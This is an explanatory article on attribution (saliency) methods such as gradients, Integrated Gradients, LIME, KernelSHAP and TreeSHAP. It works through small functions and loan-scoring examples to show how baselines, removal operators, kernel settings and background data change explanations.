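# Saliency methods for tables, images and text

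## What an attribution score measures

Saliency methods, also called attribution methods, explain individual predictions of a trained machine learning model. They score each part of an input, such as a column in a table row, a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, by how much it mattered to the model's output. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) define this formally in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. For a model f and an input x with n variables, the method produces a list of n scores, and the i-th score reflects the influence of xᵢ on f(x). The list is the attribution, and the parts that receive scores are the features. A feature need not be the smallest piece of the input. It can be a patch of pixels, a whole sentence, or a token, which is a word, a piece of a word or an image patch that the model processes as one unit.

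The usual way to show an image's scores is a heatmap laid over the picture, called a saliency map. The same term also refers to a model of human visual attention, which predicts where people look first in a picture and does not describe a classifier.

Engineers use attributions to debug models, and researchers have used them to look for shortcuts in systems that detect COVID-19. However, two methods are likely to give different attributions for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. The methods disagree partly because they compute different quantities and remove features from the input in different ways.

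### The output to be explained

An attribution explains a single number, but most models produce many. An image classifier computes a raw score, called the class score or logit, for each class, then uses the softmax function to convert the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Sarpong and Commey explain the logit, while other work explains the probability. Attributions for the two can rank features differently.

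The size of an attribution score depends on whether it measures the change in a logit or in a probability. Suppose a two-class classifier outputs logits of 5 and 0, which gives the first class a probability of 0.993. If removing a feature lowers the first logit by 2, the probability falls to 0.953, a loss of four percentage points. On another input the logits are 1 and 0, and removing a feature again lowers the first logit by 2. This time the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The two features matter equally on the logit scale, but the second matters more than ten times as much on the probability scale. A class's probability also changes when another class's logit changes, so a patch of fur can score highly for "cat" merely because it lowers the logit for "dog".

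A language model writes an answer one token at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Each token has a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, though in practice people add their logarithms. Sampling can produce a different answer to the same prompt on every run, so anyone who wants an explanation has to choose one answer first and then explain its probability. Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for large language models as largely an open problem, partly for this reason and partly because it is unclear whether to score pieces of words, words, longer spans or documents.

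### Three questions about one small function

There are at least three things one might want to know about a feature. One is how fast the output changes when the feature changes by a very small amount, which is the gradient. Another is how far the output moves when the feature goes away and everything else stays, which is the leave-one-out score. The last is what share of the whole output belongs to the feature, and this needs a starting point from which to measure "the whole". That starting point is the baseline, the value or input that stands for "this feature is absent". An attribution φ has the property of completeness if its scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline x′:

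φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, stated an early form of this under the name "summation-to-delta". Their paper also contains a tiny network for which the three questions have plainly different answers. It computes

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

and the input of interest is (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. One can think of a lender who requires one guarantor and gives no extra credit for a second.

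At (1, 1) the sum is 2, and the cap reduces the output to 1. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 1, so the output is still 1. The same is true of x₂, so both leave-one-out scores are zero. Both gradients are also zero, because lowering either feature slightly, to 0.99, gives a sum of 1.99, which is still well above the cap. But setting both features to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the output depends entirely on two features that both methods score as zero.

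Completeness rules this result out because it requires the scores to add up to 1, but it doesn't determine how to divide the 1 between the features. If x₁ is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and x₂ adds nothing; in the other order, x₂ gets the full 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature its Shapley value, 1/2. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the straight line from baseline to input, also gives each feature 1/2.

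Leave-one-out scores can just as easily add up to too much. Sarpong and Commey use the product x₁x₂ as their running example, again at (1, 1). Removing either feature takes the output to 0, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 1, and the scores add up to 2 even though the output is only 1.

| Function at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | Gradient, each feature | Leave-one-out, each feature | Output to be shared | Shapley value, each feature |
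|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The methods agree only for the plain sum. In these examples, leave-one-out assigns too little credit to features that can substitute for each other and too much to features that work only together.

The flat stretch where the gradient fails is called saturation, and it occurs in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) tested Inception, an image classifier with good accuracy, by scaling down the pixel values of thirty randomly chosen photographs and tracking the probability of the top class as the pixels returned to full strength. The probability leveled off, as did the activations in the network's intermediate layers, so the softmax, which squashes large scores, does not fully explain the flattening. The paper's explanation is that saturation sets in once the network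 has learned its features adequately and the input lies far from the decision boundary. If so, the gradient is least informative for the predictions in which the model is most confident.

Completeness solves this problem but makes the scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the first example moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the output at the baseline is already 1, so there is no difference to divide between the features and both correctly get zero. For the product, the same move gives all the credit to x₂. Neither set of scores is mistaken, since each measures differences from its own baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users choose a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

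### Taking a feature away

In the small function, a zero meant that the guarantor was absent. Real inputs seldom have a value that means absence. Most models need a value for every feature (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020, *Explaining by Removing*), so "removing" a feature nearly always means replacing it with something else. The rule for replacing it is called the removal operator. Covert and colleagues show that 26 existing methods differ only in their removal operator, the model behaviour they explain and how they summarise the effects.

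A column in a table has to hold some value, which makes it hard to represent an unknown income. A zero describes an applicant who earns nothing, and a credit model will respond accordingly. The average is also a specific income. A third option is to substitute incomes from other rows and average the model's outputs. This comes closer to "unknown" but may pair a pensioner's age with a student's income.

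Pixels have no blank setting either. Black is a colour, so blacking out part of a photograph adds a black square to it. Covert and colleagues list alternatives in use, which include replacing the pixels with a default grey, blurring them, extending the neighbouring pixels into the gap, and having a generative model paint in something likely. Each method leaves some of the original content in place or adds new content. Blurring, for instance, fails to remove large smooth objects such as mountains. Sometimes the choice can be based on the data. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues use an all-black baseline because the background is black. For DNA, which has no letter for "nothing", they use the average frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence.

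Of tables, images and text, only text allows a feature to be removed entirely. But deleting a word makes its neighbors adjacent, and the resulting text may be ungrammatical, or grammatical with a different meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "not good" can turn a negative review into a positive one.

All these operators can create off-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the model's training data. The model still returns a number for them, but there is little reason to trust it. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes a case in which a classifier may report a balloon with high probability when given an oval region of a photograph on a plain canvas. Removing the rest of the photograph has added evidence for a balloon. A change in the output can therefore mean that the missing feature mattered or that the altered input was strange, and the number alone is not enough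 to tell which.

One response is to avoid artificial edits. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises random word insertions for producing inputs unlike natural data, and instead compares inputs with real neighbours from the same dataset, which are rows that differ in only a few features. This suits tables, but it is hard to see how it would work for photographs, because two real pictures rarely differ in only one object.

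### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be good in two largely unrelated senses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. An attribution is more plausible the more closely its scores match what a person would point to.

Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that may have learned to recognise cars partly by the road beneath them. A heatmap that shows this is faithful, but it will score lower on a test that compares it with a box drawn around the car. The reverse case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, is more worrying. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If that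 explanation is plausible but unfaithful, this may be the worst outcome, because the judge would see no reason to doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, since if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They also argue that explanations can help people work better without being faithful. They describe an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model and so must depart from it somewhere, so it is more useful to ask how far it departs for a given model and kind of input.

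### Testing an attribution by removal

Nobody has a list of true attribution scores to check against, so most tests of faithfulness remove the top-scoring features and check whether the output changes, as it should if those features matter.

Petsiuk and colleagues test image attributions with two curves. The deletion curve plots the probability of the class against the fraction of pixels removed, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. A good attribution makes the curve fall steeply, so a smaller area under it is better. The insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred canvas and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Both tests require a choice of what to put in place of missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image because a classifier can mistake the shape of pixels added to a blank canvas for an object, such as a balloon. They use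 a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

The deletion and insertion curves can favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts far from it. This argument holds for the early steps, but by the end deletion is far from the real image too. Deletion also favours sharp heatmaps, which the paper's own method produces, while insertion favours the more diffuse heatmaps of its competitor RISE.

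For text, the corresponding measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. Let m(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the tokens that the attribution ranks highest. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

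A good r has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the prediction drops when r is removed, and low sufficiency, meaning that r alone nearly reproduces the prediction. The guarantor function shows why both measures are needed. Let r be x₁ only. Keeping x₁ alone leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 0, a perfect result. Removing x₁ also leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst result short of a negative one. For the product x₁x₂, both measures equal 1, so r scores well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency.

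The number of tokens in r is a free choice, so DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. As a control, they also report the same measure for tokens in random order. On film reviews, random tokens reach a comprehensiveness of 0.058, compared with 0.129 for attention weights (the weights with which a network combines its tokens), 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model to perturbed copies of the text. Attention was the least faithful of the three methods by this measure on all seven datasets, but on five of them, including film reviews, it was the most plausible, meaning that it agreed best with the passages people had marked.

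That conclusion is only as reliable as the measures, and the removal operator gives them a weakness. A partly deleted document looks different from a whole one, and a model can exploit the difference. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a detector that separates whole documents from the cut-down versions used in the test, so that the model could behave differently on each. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of attention rose from 0.05 to 0.59 while the model's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, stayed at 58.4. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, the comprehensiveness of even randomly chosen tokens rose from 0.05 to 0.65.

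## Perturbing the columns of a loan application

LIME and SHAP explain a prediction on tabular data by changing the values in a row and recording the model's new outputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to these outputs. SHAP divides the prediction among the columns by computing their Shapley values. In their general form, both work on any model because they need only its outputs.

Suppose a lender's model takes three columns, income, debt and age, and returns the probability that an applicant will repay. One applicant has a high income and little debt, and scores 0.9. A reference applicant with a low income and a large debt scores 0.2. Mixing the two rows gives the remaining scores:

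| Values taken from the applicant | Model's score |
|---|---|
| None (the reference applicant) | 0.2 |
| Income | 0.5 |
| Debt | 0.4 |
| Income and debt | 0.9 |

Changing age doesn't affect the score, because the model doesn't use it. High income adds 0.3 to the score when debt is high and 0.5 when debt is low, so income and debt interact. High income alone adds 0.3 and low debt alone adds 0.2, but together they add 0.7, and an attribution has to account for the extra 0.2.

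### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the idea that a simple model can imitate a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. LIME picks the surrogate model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here L is the error of g in reproducing the outputs of the model f on perturbed inputs, πₓ gives more weight to inputs close to x, and Ω penalises complicated surrogates. In practice g is linear and uses at most K features. Lasso regression selects these features, and ordinary least squares then fits their coefficients.

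Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to text and images. The public software also has a version for tables, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed mathematically. With its default settings and numerical columns, it works as follows:

1. LIME splits each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. The applicant's income falls in the top bin and the debt in the bottom one.
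2. It generates 5,000 artificial rows. For each column of each row it picks a bin at random, then draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of that bin.
3. It runs the model on every artificial row.
4. It recodes each row as ones and zeros, with a 1 wherever the value lies in the same bin as the applicant's.
5. It gives each row the weight exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of zeros and ν is the kernel width. The default width for d columns is √(0.75d).
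6. It fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the model's outputs from the ones and zeros. The coefficients are the attribution.

So LIME represents an absent income with an income from one of the other three quarters of the training data. The explanation refers to the bin, as in "income above 60,000: +0.36".

That figure comes from the example, if we assume the score depends only on whether income is in the top bin and debt is in the bottom one. With three columns, the default kernel width is 1.5. After weighting, low-debt rows make up 29 per cent of the sample. Income adds 0.5 in those rows and 0.3 in the rest, which averages to 0.36. The same calculation gives 0.26 for debt and 0 for age. The surrogate's intercept is 0.18, so it predicts 0.80 for the applicant, while the model's score is 0.9. LIME lacks the completeness property, and here its scores add up to 0.62, although the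 model's scores for the applicant and the reference differ by 0.7.

The default kernel is also much less local than the name LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) suggests. A row that differs from the applicant in every column has k = d, and its weight is exp(−2/3), or 0.51, however many columns there are, so the most distant rows count about half as much as the nearest. With ten columns, the chance that an artificial row shares all the applicant's bins is about one in a million, so a sample of 5,000 will almost certainly contain no such row. The coefficients therefore mostly describe the model's average behavior across the population.

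### Kernel width, bins and random seed

A narrower kernel makes LIME more local, but it also changes the coefficients. Reducing the width from 1.5 to 0.5 in the example raises the weighted share of low-debt rows from 29 to 71 per cent and the income coefficient from 0.36 to 0.44. If a column raises the model's score in some rows and lowers it in others, a different width can reverse the sign of that column's coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg found such a reversal in a model trained on wine data. At very small widths, almost every row has a weight near zero, so the penalty term dominates the regression and all the coefficients shrink to zero.

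In an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg analyzed a simplified LIME that measures distance between the raw values. They found that the width could reduce a column's coefficient to zero even when the column mattered. For the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both columns matter equally, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the second was zero. The default software does not have this fault, because its coefficients for a linear model do not depend on the width.

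They do depend on the bins. For a linear model with weight λ on a column, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficient approaches

λ × (mean of the applicant's bin − average of the other bins' means)

Suppose incomes in the training data are spread evenly from 0 to 100,000. With four bins, an applicant who earns 51,000 is in a bin with a mean of 62,500, which is about 16,700 above the average of the other bins' means. An applicant who earns 49,000 is in the bin below, where the difference is about −16,700, so an extra 2,000 of income reverses the sign of the explanation. With five bins, both applicants are in the middle one, whose mean of 50,000 equals the average of the others, and income gets a score of zero however large λ is. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect in a linear model with ten columns, where going from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close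 to zero.

Binning also gives applicants who share every bin the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently. With decision trees, which many credit models use, a column can get a positive score even if the model's output is constant around the applicant. This happens when the model gives high scores to a distant group that shares the applicant's bin in that column. Garreau and von Luxburg consider this undesirable but expect it to be less visible with many columns.

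The random seed is easier to deal with. Different seeds produce different artificial rows and so different coefficients, which is why Garreau and von Luxburg usually report 100 runs per explanation. They proved that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of rows grows, so a user can reduce this noise by generating more rows. This often takes little time. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. More rows do not help with the width or the bins, because those settings change the fixed values themselves.

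The analysis also shows that, with enough rows, LIME correctly gives a score of zero to columns that the model doesn't use, such as age in the example.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which scores each column by its Shapley value. Let v(S) be the model's output when the columns in the set S have the applicant's values and all others are absent. With d columns, the score of column i is

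φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of columns in S. The second bracket is what column i adds to the columns already present. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the columns in S come before i.

For income, S can be empty, debt alone, age alone, or debt and age together. The corresponding weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3:

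φ(income) = ⅓(0.5 − 0.2) + ⅙(0.9 − 0.4) + ⅙(0.5 − 0.2) + ⅓(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.4

Debt gets 0.3 by the same calculation, and age gets 0 because it never changes the output. The scores add up to 0.7, the difference between the outputs for the applicant and the reference. Each nonzero score is the column's separate effect, 0.3 or 0.2, plus half of the extra 0.2 that the two columns produce together.

For the capped function min(1, x₁ + x₂), both weights are 1/2, and the formula reduces to the average over two orders that gave each feature 0.5.

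Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. They require completeness, a score of zero for any missing feature, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a column contributes at least as much as before, whichever other columns are present, its score must not fall. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of effects, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. But the theorem takes v as given, so it shows how to divide the output among the columns, not how to represent an absent column.

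Equal sharing of an interaction also seems natural to people. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) told 34 participants that a patient's risk of a disease rose from 20 to 80 because the patient had both a fever and a cough. They asked the participants to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms, and an equal split was the most common answer. This is evidence that people find equal sharing plausible, but only for one very simple model.

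### KernelSHAP

Shapley values can also come out of a regression much like LIME's. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, codes each column as 1 if it has the applicant's value and 0 if it is absent, then fits a linear model to the outputs. It differs from tabular LIME in having no bins and in the weight it gives to each set of columns:

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

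C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. For the empty set and the full set, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the regression must match both outputs exactly. In the example, this fixes the intercept at 0.2 and makes the scores add up to 0.7.

That leaves six sets, each with a weight of 1/3 when there are three columns. Let a, b and c be the scores for income, debt and age. The set with income alone has an output of 0.5, which is 0.3 above the reference, so it gives an estimate of a = 0.3. The set with debt and age has an output of 0.4, so it gives b + c = 0.2, and therefore a = 0.5, since the total must be 0.7. The least-squares solution is the average of the two estimates, a = 0.4. For debt the two estimates are 0.2 and 0.4, so b = 0.3, and for age both are zero, so c = 0. These scores already add up to 0.7, and they are the Shapley values.

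The weights become very uneven as the number of columns grows. With ten columns, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a set of five has a weight of 0.0014, about a seventieth as much. KernelSHAP therefore gives the most weight to rows whose values come almost entirely from the reference or almost entirely from the applicant. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the applicant, and Lundberg and Lee point out that a regression with such weights does not recover the Shapley values.

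### The cost of exact values, and TreeSHAP

Each column can be present or absent, so d columns form 2ᵈ sets, and an exact calculation for an arbitrary model has to evaluate all of them. Three columns need 8 evaluations, twenty need about a million and thirty need about a billion. Scoring groups of columns reduces the number of evaluations. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts the columns of a credit model into six groups and computes exact Shapley values with 64 evaluations per reference applicant. The resulting explanation is less specific. If the group on revolving credit has a high score, the reader can't tell whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

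KernelSHAP usually evaluates only a sample of the sets, which adds random error and can still be slow. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor to explain 9,000 loan applicants, using 1,024 sets and 100 reference rows per applicant.

Decision trees allow an exact shortcut. To find v(S) for a single set S, the algorithm starts at the top of the tree and follows the applicant's branch wherever the tree splits on a column in S. Where the tree splits on an absent column, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. The weighted average of the leaf values it reaches is v(S).

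Repeating this for every set would still take 2ᵈ passes. TreeSHAP, from Lundberg, Erion and Lee, sends all the sets down the tree together. At each split, sets that contain the column being tested go down the applicant's branch, while the others go down both in proportion. Because the Shapley weights depend only on a set's size, the algorithm keeps a running total for each size instead of tracking each set. It updates these totals at every split and uses them at each leaf to calculate each column's contribution.

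For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, this reduces the running time from order TL2ᴰ to order TLD². Lundberg and colleagues took 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 input columns. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced the factor D² to D.

TreeSHAP uses the training data as its reference instead of one chosen applicant. Suppose the example model is a tree that splits first on income and then on debt, and that half of the training rows go each way at every split. With both columns absent, the output is the average of the four scores, 0.5. With only income present it is 0.7, and with only debt present it is 0.65. Income's Shapley value is then 0.225 and debt's is 0.175. These values are little more than half as large as before, although the applicant, model and formula are the same.

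### Choosing the background data

The rows that supply values for absent columns are called background data, and they determine what an applicant is compared with. This choice matters most when a lender has to give reasons for refusing credit. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.4 or more, and an applicant with a low income and a large debt scores 0.2. Compared with the approved applicant who scores 0.9, the refused applicant loses 0.4 through income and 0.3 through debt. If the comparison is instead with an approved applicant who has a high income and a large debt and scores 0.5, income accounts for the whole difference. Debt accounts for all of it if the approved applicant has a low income and a small debt.

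*Conditional Weight of Evidence* averages the scores over many real applicants who were approved, and takes the group of columns with the largest disadvantage as the leading candidate reason. The paper notes that the Shapley rule does not specify which approved applicants to use. Recalibrating the model can change who belongs to the comparison group.

*RelShap* (2026), by contrast, holds that the choice of background data has a negligible effect as long as its distribution matches that of the training data. This may be true of large samples, but SHAP's official tutorials widely use about 100 background rows, and with so few, the random choice of rows can alter an explanation. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a neural network trained on the German Credit dataset was highly confident in refusing an applicant. The first SHAP run gave credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration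 as the top three reasons. A second run on the same model and applicant gave savings, checking account status and credit history.

Some of that difference may come from sampling sets of columns, because German Credit's 16 columns form 65,536 sets. Hwang and colleagues also tested datasets with eight and ten columns, where 1,024 evaluations cover every set. On the two large datasets of this kind, redrawing the background rows generally changed the explanations more than retraining the model did. Summarising the training data by clusters made the runs agree better, but the results could differ sharply from those based on the full training set. Using far more background rows seems safer where computing resources allow.

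Both LIME and KernelSHAP also assume that each column means something by itself and can change independently of the others. Neither assumption always holds. Many models turn a category such as employment status into several yes-or-no columns, and varying these separately can produce an applicant who is both retired and a student. LIME draws every column separately, so its artificial rows lose even strong correlations found in the training data. KernelSHAP normally fills in absent columns without regard to the present ones, which gives marginal rather than conditional Shapley values.

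A developer can also build a model so that explanations of this kind don't reveal a column it uses. Sarpong and Commey count such manipulation among the known failures of attribution methods.

### Measured faithfulness and stability

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent test on tables in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They trained logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models on 32 classification datasets with 4 to 1,776 columns. They then explained selected predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which is leave-one-out scoring with each removed column set to its average.

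The faithfulness estimate in the table below measures how well the scores match the changes in the prediction when columns are perturbed, with 1 as the best value. Selectivity applies the deletion test for images to columns, and average sensitivity measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. Lower is better for both. Pereira and colleagues grouped the models by F1 score, and each cell gives the lowest and highest group average for inputs that all three models classified correctly.

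| Method | Faithfulness estimate | Selectivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that feature ablation leads in faithfulness partly because the method and the metric perturb columns in much the same way. A method that gives credit to columns that can substitute for each other, as Shapley values do for min(1, x₁ + x₂), will score lower on such a metric even if its attributions are correct. The three methods score almost the same on selectivity, which removes columns cumulatively.

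The settings probably hurt LIME and KernelSHAP too. Both used only 200 perturbed samples per explanation, although the datasets averaged 93 columns, and a regression with that many unknowns needs more data to give steady results. This may explain much of KernelSHAP's high sensitivity. LIME used a kernel width of 0.1, and Pereira and colleagues suggest that very narrow neighbourhoods can miss much of the model's behaviour. LIME's good stability is therefore weak evidence in its favour, since scores that barely respond to the model will also barely respond to changes in the input. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) also found LIME the most stable of six methods on German Credit.

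Feature ablation was often very stable, but its worst-case sensitivity reached 72.6 in one group of models, an extreme that the averages hide. A model's accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of its explanations. Quality correlated only weakly with the F1 score, and explanations of correct predictions scored only slightly better than explanations of wrong ones.

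## Correlated columns in a credit model

Income and debt-to-income ratio tend to be correlated, because the ratio is calculated from income. KernelSHAP ignores this correlation when it fills in absent columns, so it may give an applicant who earns 200,000 the ratio of someone who earns 15,000 and is deep in debt. The alternative is to copy the ratio only from people with similar incomes. The two procedures can give very different Shapley values for the same model and applicant.

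### Marginal and conditional values

Both procedures define v(S), the model's output when only the columns in S are known, as an average over possible values of the absent columns:

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) | Xₛ = xₛ ]

Here xₛ holds the applicant's values for the columns in S, and Xᵣ stands for the remaining columns, which vary. The marginal (or interventional) version averages over the whole population, while the conditional (or observational) version averages only over people who share the applicant's values in S.

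Suppose a model's score is simply income, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The second column is the debt-to-income ratio with its sign reversed, so that high values are good in both columns. Each column has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The applicant is at (2, 2). Among people with x₂ = 2, the average x₁ is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is the only place where the two versions differ:

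| Columns known | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 2 | 2 |
| Ratio | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Averaged over the two possible orders, marginal values give income a score of 2 and the ratio a score of 0. Conditional values give income ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.6) = 1.2 and the ratio ½(1.6 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.8. Both pairs of scores add up to 2, so both satisfy completeness, but the conditional version assigns 40 per cent of the total to the ratio, which the model does not use.

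The conditional score can also be negative. For an applicant at (2, −2), who has a high income and a bad ratio, the score is 2.8 for income and −0.8 for the ratio. The bad ratio suggests a low income, so income gets extra credit for correcting that estimate.

### The argument for marginal values

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider it a mistake to give the unused column any credit. In their example, two binary columns always have equal values and the model returns the first. Conditional Shapley values give the second column a score of ¼ or −¼.

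This is consistent with the rule that a column which contributes nothing gets a score of zero, because the rule applies to v, and a column can affect v without affecting f. Learning the ratio reveals something about income, so it changes the conditional v, even though changing the ratio while income stays fixed never changes the model's output.

Their main argument is causal. They distinguish an applicant's true income from the number in the model's income field. The causes of a person's income may be complicated, but the model's output depends only on the numbers in its fields. To find out what one field does, one should set it to a value and let the others vary as they normally would. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality, this is an intervention rather than an observation. Someone who observes a high income learns something about the debt ratio, but typing a high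 income into the form leaves the ratio field unchanged. The marginal v is exactly the expected output under such an intervention, and calculating it requires no theory of how applicants' finances work.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values and used marginal ones as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal values are the right quantity, and they warn against trying to improve SHAP by estimating conditional values more accurately.

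### The argument for staying near real data

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) made one of those efforts in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They want v(S) to be as close as possible to the applicant's score, given only the columns in S. The conditional average does this best, as measured by expected squared error. By that standard, KernelSHAP can be badly wrong when columns are correlated, even for a linear model. Aas and colleagues keep KernelSHAP's regression but draw the absent columns from an estimate of their conditional distribution.

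They also suggest adding up the scores of dependent columns and reporting only the total. In the income example, this removes the disagreement because the total is 2 either way, but the explanation is less specific, as is usual with grouping.

Marginal values describe the simple function f = x₁ well, but they are harder to defend for a complicated model that behaves erratically on combinations of values absent from its training data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which the correct explanation is known. The test uses 10,000 generated rows with 20 columns. In 99 per cent of rows, every column is a noisy reading of a single hidden value, 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five columns are noisy readings of the opposite value, which makes the row an outlier. A tree-based detector identified every outlier correctly, and a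 correct explanation should give the five largest scores to those five columns.

Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values did worse because their calculation mixes columns from rows of zeros with columns from rows of ones, which creates many new outliers. Conditional values also had an advantage in this test, because Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data, which in practice has to be estimated.

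In their other main example, on discrimination, they trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The fine-tuned model made the same predictions as the original on 98.5 per cent of the data, but its average marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both models.

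The zero is accurate in that the new model no longer responds to the sex column, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model had stopped treating men and women differently. The conditional score avoids this error because it measures what a column reveals about the output, which is also why it gave 0.8 to the unused debt ratio. It therefore can't show whether the model uses sex itself or other columns correlated with it.

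*RelShap* rules out impossible combinations of column values without estimating a conditional distribution. In its loan example, an applicant's age determines a second column called life stage. KernelSHAP still evaluates a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older", and it gives life stage the highest score, 0.23. RelShap finds the rule in the data and fills in "middle" whenever the age is 35, so life stage scores zero and age scores highest.

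These marginal values were exact, so a nonzero KernelSHAP score means that the model responds to the life-stage column, at least on some of the rows tested, although the paper calls the score an artefact. The method also keeps rows that are improbable but not impossible. It could enforce the arithmetic link between income, debt and their ratio, but not the tendency of people with high incomes to own homes.

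### Describing the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general. Marginal values suit someone who wants to know how a particular model works, while conditional values suit someone who uses the model only to learn about relationships in the world.

Their example of the first kind is a logistic regression that predicts default on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the columns by Shapley value, then replaced the values in up to ten of them with the population average, one column after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the ranking by marginal Shapley values.

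This result was close to inevitable. In a linear model with weight βᵢ on column i, the marginal Shapley value is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

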